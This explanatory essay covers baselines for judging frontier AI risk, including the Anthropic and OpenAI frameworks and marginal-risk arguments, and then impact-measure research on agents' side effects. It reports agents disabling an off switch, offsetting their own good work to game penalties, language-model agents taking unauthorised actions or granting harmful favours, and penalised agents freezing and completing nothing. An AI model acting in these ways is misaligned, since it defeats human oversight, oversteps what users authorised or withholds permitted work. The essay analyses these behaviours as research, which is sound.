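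A marginal figure leaves out the risk already in the baseline, just as "ten lives saved" left out the 110 deaths under the hospital's plan. It can also mislead when given as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, and stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

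### Four baselines for one model

Suppose a company asks volunteers to attempt 100 simulated break-ins to a computer network. With the new model's help, they succeed 50 times. The company repeats the test with similar volunteers who have other kinds of help:

| Help in the comparison test | Successes out of 100 | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | +40 |
| Best model of 2023 | 20 | +30 |
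| The company's previous model | 40 | +10 |
| A competitor's current model | 48 | +2 |

The company could truthfully report that its model adds either forty successes or two, depending on the baseline. The first figure is closer to how much AI as a whole has helped attackers, and the second is closer to what this release changes. Risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well the company's safeguards stop them, so neither figure measures it alone.

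Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used at least three of these baselines. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) measures "uplift", meaning how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company rated one risk as very low but higher than for previous models.

One threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), concerns new biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Without that footnote, a team that could get the same help from last month's models might not count as gaining anything from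 the new model.

Another threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. It is met when progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI helped much. The pace without significant AI help will probably become harder to estimate as fewer researchers work without AI, but the earlier pace stays fixed because it is a historical record.

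Williams and colleagues also list human performance on specific tasks as a baseline, which is a reference standard like the average driver. A model that only matches a human expert may still add a lot of risk, because a company can run thousands of copies of the model and few attackers can hire the expert.

### Ten releases that each add a tenth

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies don't consistently specify which type they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency and notes that most mature safety-critical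 industries judge their systems against a stable baseline.

A post-AI baseline rises with every release. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may then look safe enough on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, and each new model raises the current chance by 10%. After n releases, the chance is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

| Release | Chance of disaster per 1,000 years | Increase over the last release | Increase since the start |
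|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61 | 10% | 61% |
| 8th | 2.14 | 10% | 114% |
| 10th | 2.59 | 10% | 159% |

A company that releases any model adding no more than 10% to the risk would approve all ten, even though together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. None of the reports is wrong, and someone who had all ten could multiply the increases to get the total, so it doesn't disappear between reports as the cost of the tax cuts did. The total is missed only if nobody does the multiplication, which is more likely when several companies write the reports and use different methods. Nobody can calculate it if the reports contain only a verdict such as "no significant increase".

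Anthropic's ratings show how hard it is to track changes in risk. In February 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the August report, which called the threat misalignment, raised the rating to "low", partly because of greater uncertainty. Readers can see that the rating rose but not how much the risk grew.

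Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which type of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort. Preparing to reduce the total risk is much harder, because no single company controls it.

A pre-AI baseline has a drawback too. In the break-in test, the company's model adds 40 successes compared with no AI, but attackers could get 38 of those from the competitor's model. A regulator deciding whether to stop this release also needs to know that it adds only two successes beyond what the competitor's model provides.

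### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Role of other developers' models in its framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | May lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
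| OpenAI | May lower safeguards in the same situation, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | May relax security if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model |
| Microsoft | Measures what a model adds to other available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | Measures what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

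Meta's test can give an odd result when two companies release equally dangerous models. If either model is enough for an attack, the attack does not depend on either one in particular, so neither counts as critical.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards. The company must rigorously confirm that the other developer lacks comparable safeguards and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

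These conditions would be difficult to meet. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model may be better protected than it looks, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to underestimate its rival's safeguards.

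Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards would leave the total risk from deliberate misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the competitor's model and could easily switch to it. Suppose 60 would-be attackers use a popular model that refuses to help them, and 40 use a competitor's model that does help. If all 60 would switch to the competitor's model when refused, removing the popular model's safeguards changes nothing. But if only 20 would switch, the safeguards stop the other 40, and removing the safeguards means that all 100 attackers get help instead of 60.

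A third condition is that having both models is no more useful to an attacker than having one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, since one model may be good at a step where the other is weak.

The argument mostly fails for accidents. If a competitor's chatbot already gives its users dangerous health advice, a second chatbot that starts doing the same adds to the harm by exposing more people. The argument also fails for the risk that an AI system escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so the second model nearly doubles the risk. The models might also interact in ways that make things worse.

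Comparing a new model with those already available is most convincing when the risk is theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, guarding a company's model against thieves prevents little misuse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow this comparison for security, but Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the code allows it for safety.

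OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than the other developer would prevent companies that follow the same rule from endlessly lowering their standards in response to one another. But every company could still become almost as careless as the least careful one. European transport regulation takes the opposite approach. Its GAMAB principle, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so one company's carelessness doesn't lower the standard for the others.

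### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024, Anthropic added the broader exception in the table above. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy otherwise required safeguards that would keep risk at an acceptable level, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing if it could not provide them.

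Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that approach. It states that the old policy required Anthropic to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did, but this description omits the old policy's exception for competitors. The new policy argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, which one company cannot control. It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that can automate the work of large research teams protect their models even from very well-resourced attackers. Anthropic promises only ambitious research projects on security and better monitoring, testing and reporting.

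The policy does not let Anthropic hide a large total behind a small contribution. Its risk reports must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to what other developers' models already do. If Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must also:

- compare its models and safeguards with competitors'
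- explain how that comparison affected its assessment
- describe the benefits of continuing
- report what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

These requirements are useful, but they apply only after Anthropic itself has judged the industry-wide risk to be high. In its February report, Anthropic rated all four of the risks it examined as low or very low. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of very low. METR also criticised the sample size and question framing of a survey about how people use the models, which was one piece of the report's evidence.

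In the February report, Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade is 3% as things stand, 2.8% without Anthropic, and 1% if every developer resembled Anthropic. The marginal risk would then be 0.2 percentage points and the absolute risk 1%, even though the actual total is 3%. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is a good way to catch joint effects that each company could ignore alone, but it understates the danger if other developers are less careful.

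### Commitments that depend on competitors

Three commitments in an appendix to the policy depend on what competitors do. Two of them can require Anthropic to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if that would cost no more, but it will not necessarily delay.

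In the case in between, Anthropic does not commit to delay. It may continue if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, or if it doesn't know enough about its competitors, which Anthropic expects to happen often. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards as they are if it cannot confirm what a competitor is doing.

Anthropic remains free to do more than it has promised, as the April version states explicitly (Anthropic, 2026). The July version adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That may well be sincere, but outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a promise to consider pausing.

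### Does a careful company make the race safer?

Anthropic's case for the change is a collective action argument. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and it has less influence on regulation and other companies' behavior. The world may then be more dangerous than if that developer had continued. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

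The strongest reply is that every company in a race can have a small marginal risk while the total is enormous. An example comes from a commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Three companies each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making such a system safe. They are equally likely to get there first, and the first system decides what happens, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones later. With three companies, the chance of catastrophe is

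(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 ≈ 89.3%

With two companies, the risk is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%. Each of the three companies can therefore say that its participation adds less than three percentage points, but if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89 percentage points.

The same model can also support Anthropic's argument. Suppose one company has a 30% chance of making its system safe instead of 10%:

| Companies in the race | Chance of catastrophe |
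|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Two careless | 86.4% |
| Three careless | 89.3% |
| Two careless, one careful | 82.7% |
| Three careful | 69.4% |

If the two careless companies will continue regardless, the careful one reduces the risk by almost four points by joining them, so its marginal risk is negative. Another commenter on the post makes this point about real developers, who the commenter says work on AI because they think they improve the odds of a good future. The post's author replies that, whatever any particular person's reasons are, the post objects to how marginal risk has become an accepted concept in AI policy and is used to justify unacceptable risks.

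Both arguments take the other companies' behaviour as fixed. The policy defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But a strong new competitor may make the others hurry. If the careful company's arrival cut the careless companies' chance of making their systems safe from 10% to 4%, the risk would be 86.6%, slightly higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

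There is some evidence that Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere. Mowshowitz describes a section of the August report on how this happens. Other developers train models on the outputs of Anthropic's models and use Claude in their own work. Anthropic's research spreads, and its success attracts investment to the field. The report nevertheless concludes that the benefits of continuing outweigh the downsides. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits it lists but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about them.

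Competitors sometimes slow down. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities. Anthropic had no plans to release its own strongest model but was using it internally. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if the other companies slowed down and it did not pause internally. In that case Anthropic would be setting the pace, and the collective action argument would give it no reason to continue.

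Critics also object that a promise to stop is valuable because other people can rely on it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. When a company drops such a promise because its competitors might not stop, those competitors have less reason to expect that anyone will stop.

The post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to laboratories that experiment with dangerous viruses, and describes one so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. If nine other laboratories were equally careless, and their accidents were independent, the tenth would still add about 0.91 percentage points a month to the chance of a pandemic, almost as much as if it were the only one. An AI developer whose models could cause a catastrophe by accident is often in the same position,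 so even a correct calculation of its marginal risk does little to excuse the developer.

Anthropic and its critics largely agree that rules for all developers would be better than one company's promises. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) asks governments to make frontier developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose the results and any incidents. Without such rules, the two sides disagree mainly about what competitors would do if one leading company stopped. Anthropic has to estimate this while having a commercial interest in the answer.

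## What happens when an AI agent measures its own side effects against a baseline?

AI developers use baselines to judge a model from outside. A designer can also build a baseline into an AI agent's reward, so that the agent loses points for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Researchers call this penalty an impact measure. It makes a baseline's flaws unusually easy to see, because an agent that learns to maximise a formula tends to exploit any mistake in it. Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and use tiny simulated worlds.

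### A price for changing things

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for crossing a room quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the agent will walk through it, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but could never list everything else the agent should leave alone.

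Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed a general penalty instead. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To give that world a real probability, they imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

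The worlds with the AI on and off would soon differ almost everywhere, like the worlds with and without the bypass. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest choosing billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai, and comparing their probabilities in the two cases. The individual measurements don't have to matter to anyone. An AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of these probabilities, but its unpredictable effects on the weather would barely change them.

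Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, apply the penalty at every step. In state sₜ the agent takes action aₜ and receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment, d is the distance between the two, and β is the weight of the penalty. Only the choice of β separates intended effects from side effects in this formula. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, so β must be small enough that the reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but large enough that saving a second or two does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

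### Three baselines on a conveyor belt

| Baseline | In symbols | State it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world when the agent started |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world at step t if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world at step t if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action |

The number in brackets is the step from which the agent does nothing. The first two are the present-state and no-action baselines under other names.

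Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with using the starting state as a baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent only has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so an agent penalised for lasting departures from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. This is an example of interference, where an agent stops a change that it did not cause. A written report with the same baseline would overstate the harm done by an agent that left the dish alone, because it would list the eaten sushi as a loss. If the agent took the dish instead, the report would omit the harm to the customer, since the sushi would still be there.

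The inaction baseline solves this problem because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. It creates a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. The agent lifts the vase off at step 2 of 20 and loses one point for every step at which the world differs from the baseline.

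| After lifting the vase off | Points, inaction baseline | Points, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves it on the floor | 50 − 19 = 31 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| The agent puts it back, and it is broken by step 6 | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

Under the inaction baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase does best by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back to break. This is called offsetting, because the agent undoes its own good work to return the world to the baseline. A report based on inaction would correctly describe a plain rescue as one vase saved. If the agent then put the vase back, the report would give the net effect as zero and omit that the agent had saved the vase and then sent it to be smashed. The report could also omit harm that two agents cause together, when each would have done the other's part if the other hadn't acted.

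Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of it when they revised their paper. Once the vase is on the floor, an idle agent would leave it there, so the agent receives no penalty for doing the same. It receives one penalty for lifting the vase and would receive another for putting it back. It also has no reason to touch the sushi.

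A report on this baseline would list the rescue and the smash as separate effects. But each entry's baseline already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. If an agent empties a warehouse one box at a time, every entry records the loss of one box, and a reader who sees only the latest entry does not learn that the warehouse was once full. The report can also miss delayed effects unless its forecasts extend far enough ahead.

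According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline assumes something different about what keeps the world suitable for people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already arranged well. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way will arrange it well. The stepwise baseline allows for people and other processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does.

### Three ways to measure distance

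The agent also needs a number for how far the world is from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three measures:

- **Unreachability** is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), where R is how easily the agent can get from the current state to the baseline state. R is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there.
- **Relative reachability** is the average, over all states s, of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0). It measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline, and by how much.
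- **Attainable utility** replaces the states with a set of goals. It is the average change in the best score the agent could achieve on each goal.

The first measure assigns the maximum penalty to a single irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one. Under the other two measures, the penalty increases with the damage.

A third simulated world, called Box, tests this difference. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to one side and can still move it afterward. Even this push isn't fully reversible, because after moving the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of it.

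### Results by baseline and distance measure

Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. They scored its behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (ideal) on a scale hidden from the agent.

| World and distance measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Good | Good | Good |
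| Sushi, relative reachability | Interferes | Good | Good |
| Sushi, attainable utility | Interferes | Good | Good |
| Vase, unreachability | Good | Offsets | Good |
| Vase, relative reachability | Good | Offsets | Good |
| Vase, attainable utility | Good | Mostly offsets | Good |
| Box, unreachability | Box stuck | Box stuck | Box stuck |
| Box, relative reachability | Good | Good | Good |
| Box, attainable utility | Good | Good | Good |

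The vase rows cover versions that treat a state as less reachable, or a goal as less valuable, the longer the agent would take to reach it. Without this discount, neither unreachability nor relative reachability that counts only losses causes offsetting. The agent could always put the vase back, so lifting it off incurs no penalty and there is nothing to offset.

With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the agent can never return to the exact starting state. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the agent does.

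An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these two worlds mainly test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline lowered the score to 0. The box world was the only one where the agent needed a penalty to behave well.

For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best average on the hidden scale. The good results therefore show that a combination can work when somebody already knows the right behaviour, but a designer in a new setting would have to choose β without that knowledge.

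### Random goals and an off switch

Turner and colleagues used attainable utility with goals generated at random. The agent's penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is the best score the agent could go on to achieve on random goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. They used 30 goals, although five were enough to avoid the side effects. Spilled paint or a broken machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, so a random sample can reveal damage that no designer thought to list.

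They then kept this distance measure and changed only the baseline, in five small worlds:

| Test | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a crate out of a corner | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leave the off switch working | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
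| Let a pallet reach the person it is heading for | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last two rows repeat the pattern of offsetting and interference. The off-switch result is less clear, because Krakovna and colleagues found that their agents did leave the switch alone with the starting-state baseline. That result evidently depends on details of the penalty other than the baseline.

One such detail is whether the penalty counts gains in ability. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more than one about to be shut down, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage disabling the switch. The stepwise version in the table passes because it counts any change in ability. When Turner and colleagues counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch.

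### A penalty that made agents destroy more

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tested side effects in a larger and less predictable world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns are often in the way and don't affect its task reward. Some levels also contain "spawners", which produce yellow cells at random.

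The researchers penalised the agent for every cell that differed from the start of the level, apart from its own cell and its goals. This is cheap to calculate because it needs no simulation of a world without the agent. But they scored the resulting side effects against inaction, by comparing 1,000 later states of the board with 1,000 from a board the agent had never touched. They tested the agents on 100 levels, ten times each. On levels with red cells to remove and spawners, the averages were:

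| Penalty weight | Task completed | Damage to green patterns | Damage to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone gives a yellow score of about 0.1, so the unpenalised agent left the yellow patterns almost untouched. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent wiped out nearly all of them, because each new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting board. This reduced its side effects as measured in training, but the damage as measured in testing was close to the maximum. With a weight of 1.5, the agent was safe only because it did almost nothing.

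The same penalty worked better on levels without spawners, where little changes by itself, so the starting state is close to the inaction baseline. When the agent had red cells to remove, a penalty weight of 2 cut damage to green patterns from 0.27 to 0.10, but the agent also completed less of the task (53%, down from 76%).

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility to SafeLife. They compared each action with doing nothing at that step, and used a single goal that a neural network had derived from random exploration. Compared with the same learning method without a penalty, the results were:

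| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | Similar | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns near spawners | 111% | 39% |

On two of the three tasks without spawners, agents trained with a starting-state penalty caused less damage than the attainable-utility agents but earned less reward. Near spawners, they wandered about and usually earned no reward.

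Surprisingly, a penalty raised the reward in two tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning. They tested the agents on the same levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on a wider variety of levels. A much heavier penalty made the agents stop moving.

### Keeping future tasks possible

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer do a task that involves putting flowers in it. The paper's agent therefore earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, where each task is to reach a randomly chosen state.

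They also defined interference exactly. The extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, without the task reward, some behaviour earns more than a default policy such as doing nothing. The simple version of their method fails this test in the sushi world, because tasks that involve the sushi stay possible only if the agent takes it from the customer.

To fix this, they compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing since the start. If the agent needs n steps to finish a future task and the copy needs n′, the task is worth γ^max(n, n′), where γ is slightly less than 1, so the slower of the two sets the value. After the customer has eaten the sushi, the copy can never finish a task that needs the sushi. The task is therefore worth nothing to the agent either, and it gains nothing by taking the dish.

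The exact version took the sushi in every episode without this comparison and never with it. A neural network approximation reduced the rate from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, an agent with no extra reward caused three side effects per episode, and the approximate method cut this to about one. The exact method ran out of memory.

This method uses the inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues now recommend over the stepwise baseline, which can miss delayed effects. The change may bring back offsetting. They show that in worlds without chance, their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which led to offsetting with the inaction baseline in the earlier vase tests. None of the 2020 experiments tested for offsetting, so they don't settle which baseline is better.

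### What later work kept and changed

Recent researchers still compare an agent's actions with doing nothing, but some also give the agent a reason to help. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stepwise baseline and tests it with an old Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one simulated version, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path. An agent with no penalty smashed it to get past, which freed the trapped person 98.7% of the time. An agent with a stepwise penalty freed the person 0.3% of the time.

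The person would have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing, so the agent received no penalty for leaving them there. The rule that protected the sushi customer's lunch also discouraged a rescue. Tong and colleagues added a reward for improving the other person's prospects compared with doing nothing. Across four versions with a trapped person, the agent then rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time. In the simplest version without a trapped person, it still left about 99% of the vats intact.

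Other researchers have moved from simulated grids to language models that use software. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalises each action of such an agent by how far several overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for a cautious action, such as doing nothing or deferring to somebody else. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also defines side effects by comparison with a null action. However, it counts only changes that the agent cannot quickly and freely reverse, and only in listed outside systems, such as payment records and databases. A short list is practical for a contract, but it brings back the problem of having to think of everything that belongs on it.

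Penalties can reduce useful work along with harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents granted one another favours that could damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 24.1% in situations designed as traps. The agents also granted a smaller share of requests, down from 77.5% to 70.5%.

*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising specific bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command, and never penalising a lack of progress. It also recommends keeping a reward for finishing the task. Agents trained with the penalty alone stopped acting and completed nothing, much like the SafeLife agents with the heaviest penalties.

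A bigger change is to compare an agent's actions with what its user authorised, instead of with a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. Sending an email the user asked for changes the world but breaks no rule, so nobody has to find a value of β that permits it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this comparison to test 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal.

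This standard depends on how clear the request is. The violation rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. The standard also leaves out harm that the user authorised, which a comparison with inaction would count.

### Penalising an agent and informing a reader

The experiments show which baselines lead agents to behave badly, but a baseline that works well in a penalty may not work well in a report. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that work on side effects uses a baseline to constrain an agent, whereas the paper uses one to judge how well things turned out. Its baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and anything below it counts as harm.

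A knocked-over vase also puts the world's value below that baseline, so they add a second reference point for scale: the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want. In one of their examples, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has removed half of what people stood to lose. A reader can't judge the harm this way from the size of a penalty, because the designer chooses β to get the right behaviour.

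A reader also needs to know whether each change is good or bad, but the penalties in these experiments either ignore that or count only losses. If a report compares stopping after each step with stopping just before it, the effects of the steps add up to the effect of the whole plan against inaction, as the costs of the two tax decisions did under current law. For the agent that rescues the vase and puts it back, the effects are +1 and −1 vase, for a total of 0. A report can give all three numbers, so its reader learns about both the smash and the net result. But a penalty based on the total would again encourage the agent to offset its effects. To discourage offsetting, the designer has to penalize the second step without giving the agent credit for cancelling the first.

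A report can show the starting-state and inaction comparisons side by side, but an agent has to combine everything into one score. Adding a starting-state penalty to an inaction penalty could therefore give the agent a reason both to take the sushi and to put back the vase.

A report also has to describe what changed. Attainable utility works with random goals because the agent only needs to know that an action would close off many possibilities. But a councillor who reads that a bypass reduces the average achievability of 30 random goals by 4% doesn't learn how it would affect traffic or the meadow.

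A misleading baseline in a report does not by itself give anyone a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, but it can once somebody rewards or punishes people according to the report. For example, if a regulator fines a forestry company for every change in a wood since the company took it over, the company has a reason to pull up saplings that would have grown there without it, just as the SafeLife agent destroyed the yellow cells.

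## Why is "doing nothing" hard to define, and when is it the wrong comparison?

In the simulated sushi restaurant, "do nothing" was one of the agent's moves, and the programmers had defined its consequences exactly. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who ran those tests with colleagues, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that in the real world "doing nothing is not so well defined", which may make such penalties hard to use there. The difficulty is clearest in systems that are already moving. A cleaning robot can do nothing by standing still, but a car on a motorway will leave the road within seconds if its driver does nothing.

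### Crashes that only a sleeping driver would cause

Suppose a car on a winding road would run off the tarmac ten seconds after its driver let go of the wheel. Compared with doing nothing, steering prevents a crash. An analyst who repeats this comparison every ten seconds will credit the driver with preventing 360 crashes in an hour. This count is misleading because only a driver who had fallen asleep would have let the car crash, and after crashing at the first bend it could not have gone on to crash at the second.

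The result depends on what the analyst assumes will happen after the moment in question:

| After steering round the bend | After not steering | Apparent effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | No more steering | Prevents a crash, at every bend |
| No more steering | No more steering | Moves the crash to the next bend |
| Normal driving | Normal driving resumes | Prevents a crash only if a brief lapse would cause one |

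The 360 crashes come from the first row. Turner and colleagues calculated their penalty as in the second row. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that in such a forecast an agent can jump but can't prepare to land. They suggest forecasting the agent's own later behaviour instead. But they would still compare that forecast with inaction, which is the comparison in the first row. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes a related "winding road" problem, where the agent can lose points at every bend just for staying on the road.

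*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses the comparison in the third row, with the same later behaviour on both sides. That seems the most sensible way to judge one turn of the wheel, but it doesn't show how dangerous the whole trip was.

Lindner and colleagues object to inaction as a baseline mainly because a baseline is supposed to describe safe behaviour, and inaction is unsafe for anything that needs continuous control. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. If software takes over from a human driver on the motorway, the car is already moving when the software starts, so doing nothing from that point is still unsafe. Experts could design a safe default by hand, but this takes a long time and is not always possible.

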